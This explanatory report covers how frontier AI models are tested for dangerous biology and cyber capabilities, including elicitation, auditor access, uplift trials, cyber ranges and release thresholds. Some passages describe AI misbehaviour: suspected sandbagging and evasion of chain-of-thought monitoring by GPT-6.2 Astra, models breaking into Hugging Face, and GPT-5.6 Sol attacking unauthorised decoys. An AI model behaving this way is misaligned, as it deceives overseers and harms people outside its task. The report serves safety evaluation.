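GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 have identical weights, so they should have the same knowledge. Yet their unadjusted scores are 15 points apart, and after the adjustment GPT-6 Astra, which refuses more, scores higher. If the test conditions were otherwise equal, GPT-Rosalind-6 gives the better estimate for both models, between 47 and 51 questions. GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score of 54 is then probably at least three too high. That error is tolerable in a deliberately cautious estimate, but an examiner would be wrong to conclude from the adjusted scores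 that GPT-6 Astra knows more than GPT-Rosalind-6.

### Getting the best out of a model

Even without refusals, a model rarely does its best on a first attempt with a plain prompt. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out its best performance through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or training. Someone planning serious harm may work hard at this, so an audit that makes little effort will probably underestimate the danger.

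Tools are the simplest thing to add to a model before testing it. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could predict which proteins bind to a target, it gave the model a computer, a browser and predicted 3D structures, so that a lack of tools would be less likely to explain a failure.

How repeated attempts help depends on whether the user can recognise success. In cyber, an attacker usually knows at once whether an attack worked. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports a test on recently disclosed browser flaws, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Two attempts would then give GPT-6 Astra a 53% chance, almost the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's with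 one. In practice, some flaws are much harder than others and failures tend to cluster on them, so the older model would probably need more than one extra attempt. Still, an attacker can buy more attempts, and a single-attempt score doesn't account for this.

Checking an answer in biology may take weeks of laboratory work, so taking the most common of 32 answers is useful because the user doesn't need to know which one is right. If a model picks the right option half the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over three wrong ones, the right option will almost always win the vote. Voting doesn't help on questions where the model picks one wrong option more often than the right one.

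More time to think can also make up for missing specialist training. GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs with roughly ten times the computing budget per answer, did better at virology troubleshooting than GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI had trained on extra biology data but not specifically on virology. That extra training did help elsewhere. On a test of practical laboratory work, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Further training can therefore add ability as well as remove refusals, and even a safeguard-free variant isn't a true maximum for someone who can retrain the model. (Attempts to restore knowledge that a developer has deliberately removed are a separate kind of test.)

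An outside examiner often needs the developer's advice on elicitation, because the developer knows the model best. OpenAI suggested ways for SecureBio to bring out GPT-6.2 Astra's full capabilities, while SecureBio kept control of the method. This seems sensible, but it only works if the developer is willing to help an outsider get high scores that could delay its own product.

### Did GPT-6.2 Astra hold back?

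Elicitation depends on the model trying to answer correctly. Correcting for refusals doesn't help with sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. A related problem is *evaluation awareness*, where a model recognises that it's being tested. A model could recognise a test and still do its best, but it would have to recognise the test to deliberately behave differently in it.

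OpenAI looks for this in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When the model writes there about how someone will grade or monitor it, OpenAI calls this "verbalized metagaming". If the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". Both measures miss anything the model doesn't write down. thezvi thinks GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations without always saying so, and that we should presume GPT-6.2 Astra is worse.

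His suspicion about biology starts with OpenAI's own results, in which GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the High-level biology tests and improved only slightly on the Critical-level ones. That is surprising given the gain in general science that OpenAI reported at launch. He also sees possible signs of sandbagging in the model's answers to SecureBio and in some of the UK AI Security Institute's work. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, so a transcript with no signs of sandbagging is now weaker evidence that the model tried its best.

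The scores don't fit deliberate underperformance very well, though. A model that held back on dangerous subjects should do so on human pathogens before ordinary molecular biology, and SecureBio's results showed the opposite. GPT-6.2 Astra also did much better than GPT-6 Astra at exploiting browser flaws, which is in the domain OpenAI restricts most tightly. A model trying to avoid restrictions would have had at least as much reason to fail there. The gain on general science is also weak evidence that the model held back, because that test involves working through a computer terminal, and a model can get better at that without learning any virology.

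thezvi has a possible reply, which is that he doesn't claim the model had a plan. He thinks it held back "whether or not that was a conscious choice". Safety training could produce something like this if it taught the model to be less forthcoming whenever a request looks dangerous. The swapped DNA sequences show that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes does less than the user asked without refusing. This is a more plausible story than strategic deception, and it could help explain why the model struggled to come up with new threats. But the experts in that exercise used a safeguard-free variant, Turner notes, so some of the caution would have had to survive the removal of the refusals.

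The evidence for sandbagging therefore looks weak, but examiners could test for it more directly. They could fine-tune the model on some of a test's questions and then give it the rest. If a small amount of training raised its score very sharply, the model probably had the ability already. They could also disguise a dangerous-biology test as routine work and see whether the score changes. Outside auditors seldom have the access they would need to fine-tune the model.

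### What outside auditors get to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an auditor's access into access to the model, information about it, and time. An auditor with *black-box* access can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. *Grey-box* access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. *White-box* access lets the auditor inspect the whole system and fine-tune it. The paper combines these types of model access with different amounts of information to define three access levels.

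| Level | Model access | Information | Where it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the audit's result |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies are expected to provide "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues wrote the levels to clarify it.

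Under this classification, testing a safeguard-free variant still counts as black-box access, because the auditor sees only its outputs. Using this variant removes refusals, a large source of underestimates, but leaves other sources. With grey-box access, an auditor could read the probabilities of the four options in a multiple-choice question directly instead of estimating them from 32 attempts. With white-box access, the auditor could run the fine-tuning check for sandbagging.

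Auditors usually get black-box access, limited information that they often can't verify, and days rather than weeks to do the work. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had 15 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra, from first access to final report, but only a week was left when the updated configurations arrived. Charnock and colleagues put the longest assessments at more than 20 working days. Short audits are a particular problem for agent tests, where an auditor may need several days to find out that a model failed because of a broken tool.

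Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, the best current practice, to AAL-4, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend AAL-1 for advanced models generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-2, auditors would use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company itself more broadly. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

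An auditor with extensive access to a safeguard-free variant might still have to take the company's word that it came from the same checkpoint as the product. If it came from an earlier, weaker checkpoint, every score would be too low, and the outputs might not reveal the mistake.

Charnock and colleagues list several reasons for companies to resist deeper access. An auditor who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers learns how to get past them, and that information would help an attacker if it leaked. A dishonest auditor could use a version without refusals to commit the harm the audit is about. Grey-box data can reveal trade secrets. For example, researchers have worked out a model's internal dimensions from its output probabilities. Auditors who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and supervising auditors takes staff time.

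The paper answers that other industries handle similar problems with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. This is fairly convincing for trade secrets, since a company can sue over a leaked design. It is less convincing for a working method of defeating biological safeguards, which nobody can recall once it leaks. Secrecy is also risky, because an audit that misses a dangerous ability may lead the company to release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

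As a compromise, auditors could work through a controlled interface that lets them request a fine-tuning run and see the resulting scores without holding the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar compromises for documents, such as letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive ones, on the company's premises. The interface might be enough for the sandbagging question, but the company would still be running the computers, so the auditors would have to trust that it had trained the right model in the way they asked.

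## Does a high score mean real help to an attacker?

The scores so far measure how well a model answers examiners' questions. An attacker already has a search engine, some skills and perhaps colleagues, so the danger depends on how much the model adds to those. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. To measure it, researchers need to compare a group that has the model with a group that doesn't.

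Researchers can report a model's effect on success rates as a ratio or in percentage points, and the two can leave different impressions. If 5% of people succeed without a model and 17% succeed with it, the model has more than tripled the success rate, but 83% still fail. The ratio matters more to someone worried about a large population of would-be attackers, because it shows how many times as many would succeed, while the percentages are more useful for predicting whether a particular person would.

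### Fixing the rules in advance

Researchers who choose their outcome measure after seeing the data can usually find one that shows what they expected. Before a trial begins, researchers should therefore decide who takes part, what the control group may use, what the task is, how long participants have and what counts as success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers registered their design before the trial began.

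They recruited 153 adults from the Boston area, each with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates and half were from biological fields, so they were not a random sample of the public.

The control group of 76 people could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post. The researchers blocked every chatbot they knew of. This is a demanding comparison, and the right one, because without internet access for the control group, the results would have overstated the models' help by including information that a search engine can find. The other 77 people had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone got four hours of training in using such models before an independent statistician assigned them to groups.

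The tasks were safe stand-ins for rebuilding a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants learned to measure small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless laboratory virus and measured RNA. The researchers told them the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, with unlimited attempts.

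The main outcome was finishing all three middle tasks: cells, DNA assembly and virus production. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers relaxed three criteria. On the second day, they added an easier passing grade for the liquid-measuring task. They reduced the DNA required in the assembly task before anyone had submitted a sample, and relaxed the criterion for virus production after the sessions had ended. They made the last change before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group, so it is unlikely to have favoured either.

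### What happened in the laboratory

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table shows this result and the more detailed ones. A ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
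| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Core sequence, pooled estimate | | | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

Among the success rates here, only the cell result for regular attenders is statistically significant (P < 0.05). It isn't very strong evidence, because it leaves out 25 people who stopped coming or missed too many sessions, it is one of several comparisons, and the test was one-sided, which makes it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. But the group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

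The last two rows come from a Bayesian analysis that the researchers added after they saw how few people had finished. It treats the five tasks as related, so evidence from one informs the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in individual skill. On this analysis, models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an 85.5% probability that they help at all.

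### Why "no significant difference" isn't "no help"

A non-significant result means that chance could plausibly have produced the gap between the groups. This trial was too small to detect help reliably, so its result doesn't rule out that models help.

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to finish, but completion rates were near 6%. At those rates, they calculate that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of finishing only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. So even if models had doubled the odds, the trial would probably have found no significant difference.

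Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains this in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. A person has to succeed at every task to complete the sequence, so the chances multiply and few people finish. One or two lucky participants can therefore change the result. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead by 7.8% to 6.6%.

The models' advantage is clearer in partial progress than in completed tasks. The researchers broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group succeeded. We would expect this if models helped people start and get further but often didn't help them finish. Partial progress matters for security because an attacker, unlike a participant, doesn't have to stop after eight weeks.

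The trial is evidence against very large uplift, though. The top of the interval for a typical task is 2.62, so models of that generation probably didn't make the average novice at least three times as likely to succeed. The trial doesn't settle whether an uplift of 1.4, or even 2.6, is enough to worry about. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

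### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The result may mean that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which no chatbot can convey in text. If so, better models wouldn't change much. It may instead mean that the models of 2025 gave bad advice, in which case the result will go out of date as models improve.

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND tested these explanations by going back to the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on how participants in the DNA task chose which fragments to join and by what method, a step that requires no manual skill. In the model group, 56 people requested the correct fragments, but many of them ordered several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 finished, a success rate of 41%. The original figures,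 12 out of 56, imply a rate of only 21% and suggest that about four in five failed at the manual work.

This also fits an odd result in the trial, where the model group did worse at only one of the 22 steps, which was completing the DNA task. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

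The bad advice may have kept some people in the model group from finishing the task. Sixty people in that group requested materials. If all of them had used a workable combination and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, but the advice alone could still plausibly have made a large difference.

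Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems likely, although a novice still has to recognise better advice and carry it out. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

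Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on attackers lacking them. The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor. But very few people completed the whole sequence, even though they didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. The need for tacit knowledge seems to be a weaker barrier to single techniques than many experts assumed, but a long project still seems difficult for a beginner.

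### The same kind of help on a screen

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without models, and 47 people with science and programming backgrounds did the coding tasks, typically one each. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

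*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy was only about 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices with models were still wrong most of the time. (These rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so the headline number presumably comes from a statistical adjustment.) The study also has weaknesses that the laboratory trial avoided. Much of it depends on ten people, some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, and a few found questions from two of the public tests online.

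Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a result whose interval starts at 2.63. Participants in both trials used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models can't explain much of the gap between the results. The gap more likely comes from what each trial measured. In a written test, the user only has to pass on a correct answer from the model to succeed, while in a laboratory the user has to act on the answer and notice when it is wrong.

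Even on the written tests, novices using models scored lower than the models did alone. Hindustan Times reports that novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' 22%, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. An auditor who has only the model's own score should therefore expect it to overstate how much the model currently helps a beginner. That gap could shrink as people get better at using models or models get better at guiding them. It may already be smaller for trained biologists, who can ask precise questions and reject bad answers.

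### The developers' own trials

Developers have also run their own uplift trials, mostly by asking people to write plans. OpenAI's early-warning study of GPT-4, published in January 2024, tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, giving some the model and others only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

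Anthropic then ran longer trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials showed notable uplift and contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Zhang and colleagues also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a group that small, one unusually good plan can noticeably change the average.

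More recent Anthropic trials have included trained biologists. People with PhDs who used Claude Opus 4.5 did about twice as well on a virus-reconstruction task as those who had only the internet. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that biologists with access to models scored 0.64 on average and those without scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. However, graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

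These trials suggest that models improve experts' written plans at least as much as beginners', and possibly more. They can't show whether the experts would also have carried out their plans better, and no published trial seems to have tested experts using models in a laboratory. This is a serious gap, since an expert needs less help to become dangerous.

### Why the laboratory result ages quickly

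The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, about fifteen months before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Participants spent most of it using models from before GPT-5. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because users may later have better tools built around the models.

Some officials already thought models were more helpful than the trial suggests. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK's science ministry, describes models as helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that they previously couldn't have done. The release is weaker evidence than the published trial because it doesn't give the group sizes or success rates behind this claim. But it is a reason not to treat one trial with very low completion rates as conclusive, even for 2025 models.

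No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, because the earlier trial took four people more than a year. METR (2026) puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. METR thinks later trials could be faster and that AI companies could pool money to pay for them. A developer deciding on a release within weeks still couldn't wait for one, so it has to rely on test scores and trials of older models.

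Knowledge scores have risen a lot since 2025, and the kind of mistake that held participants back in the old trial has become less common. The estimate of 1.4 is therefore probably too low for a novice using a late-2026 model without safeguards. It is unclear how much too low, because nobody knows how many of the people who failed would have succeeded with good advice.

### Letting a model attack a simulated network

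Cyber examiners can avoid part of this problem by letting a model carry out a whole attack in a *cyber range*, a simulated network of machines and services that experts build. AISI designs its ranges around a chain of steps that starts once the attacker has some access to the network.

One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range and a second one that imitates an industrial control system. It solved the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, and expected it to do better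 with a larger computing budget.

According to Engadget, AISI then spent five months building a much harder test network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network of a fictional research company, with three separate sections and protections such as encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. A model starts connected to the network but without login details, and has to obtain a secret that gives it control over the research section.

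In results AISI published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Mathur reports that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck is not a good explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row, which would happen less than 5% of the time if its true success rate on this range were below about 78%.

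AISI didn't run an uplift trial, which would measure how much the models help a human attacker, but we can still infer something from its results about uplift for unskilled people. Someone with no hacking experience would almost never get through such a network alone, so if they could set the model running, nearly all of its success would be uplift. A skilled team might eventually get in without the model, and would gain mainly speed and lower costs.

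### How far the simulation is from a real company

Apart from the missing safeguards, the test's main limits were in the simulated network. It ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. The median run took more than 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team a lot of time to notice something. Examiners also had to turn off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. That could matter quite a bit, since the goal of the test was to obtain a login secret.

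The configuration error in the network's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the result mostly shows what they could do once they already had access to the internal network. The error doesn't explain the gap between models, however, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening and still failed. AISI plans to test later models from starting points both outside and inside the network.

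Some differences may make the simulation harder than a real attack. The fictional company had none of the old, neglected machines that attackers often look for. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks its network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. The simulation also left out the cloud services that most companies now rely on for logins and security, so it is hard to say how well the success rate would apply to those companies.

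This is much stronger evidence of practical ability than a quiz score, because the models completed the attack instead of describing it. The largest remaining unknown is how well they would perform against active defence. Testing them on a range with a professional team trying to stop them would show this and how often they get caught.

### What records of real misuse add

How people have already tried to use the models is another source of evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five involved biological research that could support weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of these five cases, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Fox Business' *Anthropic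 says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* adds that Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards in response.

These cases don't show that anyone was about to make a weapon, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do. The same experiments can help scientists prepare for a pandemic, and a skilled user can hide the real purpose. Anthropic concludes that state actors of concern have significant research programmes with both peaceful and harmful uses, and regularly get around its access controls. If that is right, the people behind these cases had far more training than the participants in the laboratory trial, so a trial on novices is weak evidence of how much Claude helped these people.

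The harm is clearer in the cyber cases, because investigators could often see what the attackers stole. In one, a criminal group took login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic judges uplift in these cases by the speed, scale and depth that the AI added, and believes that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. That judgement is informed, but there was no control group, and the same criminals might have achieved a good part of this with ordinary software.

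Records like these are also a highly selected sample. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical. Its separate analysis of accounts banned for malicious cyber activity covered only the 832 with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Misuse rates therefore can't be calculated from counts of such cases, and a rise from one report to the next could be due to better detection.

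The cases a company misses probably differ from those it finds. Several groups in Anthropic's report split their work across many sessions so that no single conversation revealed their aim, and a more careful group might have escaped notice. A company also sees only how its own product is used. One China-based user ran a second model on a private network alongside Claude, and Anthropic could not see what that model contributed. Companies often cannot see the outcome either. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets came back within hours of a failed test launch to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic later banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

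The absence of cases is even harder to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The safeguards on those models may have deterred or stopped attackers, as Anthropic suggests for cyber misuse. But fewer attackers may have had access to the models, or those who did may have been better at hiding.

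## How does a test result lead to a restriction?

Developers have to decide what to release even though test scores, trials and misuse records leave a lot of doubt. They compare the evidence with capability thresholds in their safety policies. Whether a result leads to a restriction depends on where the threshold is and how sure the developer has to be that the model has reached it.

### The thresholds in force

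OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels in each domain, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one at Critical creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in one of the ways the company has identified.

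| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without a human | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
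| OpenAI High, cyber | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | As for biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without a human, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general goal | The same halt as for biology |
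| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "ASL-3" protections |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
| Google DeepMind, chemical to nuclear, level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case and internal approval before outside release |
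| Google DeepMind, cyber, level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same |

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a package of classifiers, access rules for trusted users, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

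The companies differ most in when their duties begin. For misuse, Google requires an acceptable level of risk only before outside release, so it can keep developing the model and using it internally. OpenAI's Critical level also applies during development. Anthropic's policy now has no cyber threshold, although METR listed cyber operations among the subjects of an earlier version. A model that broke through the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network could trigger duties at OpenAI or Google. Anthropic could choose to restrict such a model, but its policy doesn't set a level of hacking skill at which it must.

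These thresholds are defined by words like "meaningful" and "significantly" rather than by test scores, so someone has to interpret them. At OpenAI, staff run automated tests with indicative thresholds and send the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study, before it makes a recommendation based on all the evidence. It can also discount a score if the method behind it looks unreliable.

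### Two rules of proof

A company can wait to restrict a model until the evidence shows that it has reached the threshold, or it can restrict the model unless the evidence rules that out. Suppose the staff think there is a 30% chance that a model can meaningfully help a novice. Under the first rule, the company would release the model without special safeguards, and under the second it would add them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has stated what probability would count as "shown" or "ruled out".

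The second rule fits the evidence better, because a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic adopted a version of this rule in October 2024, when it began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Google's "alert thresholds" have a similar effect, since they are meant to be triggered before a model reaches the critical level.

The problem with the second rule is that models eventually become too capable for a company's tests to rule anything out. Anthropic (2026) described this problem in February for its threshold on AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but found that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

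Developers made the first precautionary decisions in biology in 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model had reached the relevant threshold, then called CBRN-3, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates software for its user, as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

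Precaution caused fairly little disruption in both cases. The companies had prepared the safeguards in advance, and both products launched with restrictions on a narrow range of requests. If the companies were wrong about the danger, some biologists got unnecessary refusals until someone adjusted the classifiers.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

Precaution is more disruptive at OpenAI's Critical level, because it can stop work on the model itself. OpenAI first faced this in August 2026, when it concluded after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. It disclosed this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

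OpenAI acted before it had a final answer. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI collected more evidence. It ran the version of ExploitBench meant to avoid memorised answers, using 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 had become public only between June and August 2026. Astra needed far less output than GPT-5.6 Sol to exploit them.

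Even this test mainly measures whether a model can exploit a flaw that someone else has found. The Critical threshold also requires finding new flaws, so two other results are more relevant. During the V8 test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It combined them to break out of the browser's protective isolation and, separately, to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

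OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). The published evidence is strong, but it doesn't quite match the wording of the threshold, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI described results from a browser, a browser component and an operating system, and did not explain how much human experts contributed. In its announcement, it paraphrased the requirement about human intervention as working "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to meet. OpenAI may have unpublished results that meet the full threshold. If not, the designation was partly precautionary, which seems right given how much Astra had already done.

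### The work OpenAI paused

The pauses had begun before the Astra finding. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, so that it could improve isolation and monitoring. It held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for future Astra versions longer. It restarted the largest on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. Stronger monitoring also used computing power, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead at about 20%.

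Whether OpenAI followed its own framework depends on how much proof triggers the duty to halt. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. If that duty began when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical capability, it applied from 7 August, and OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work after that date under stricter controls. If the duty began only with the designation, OpenAI had restarted its largest run four days before it applied. OpenAI could reply that the new controls were the required safeguards and were in place before the restart.

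That reply is hard to check because the framework doesn't define the Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin, but Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version in late October. OpenAI therefore decided what a Critical model required while preparing to release one.

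### From designation to release

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. It limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version with tighter refusals and classifiers.

OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and a model acting on its own. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Because Astra didn't refuse every request, OpenAI also relies on classifiers and on tracking suspicious accounts. To test whether the models would act on their own, OpenAI gave them very difficult hacking tasks along with decoy targets they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

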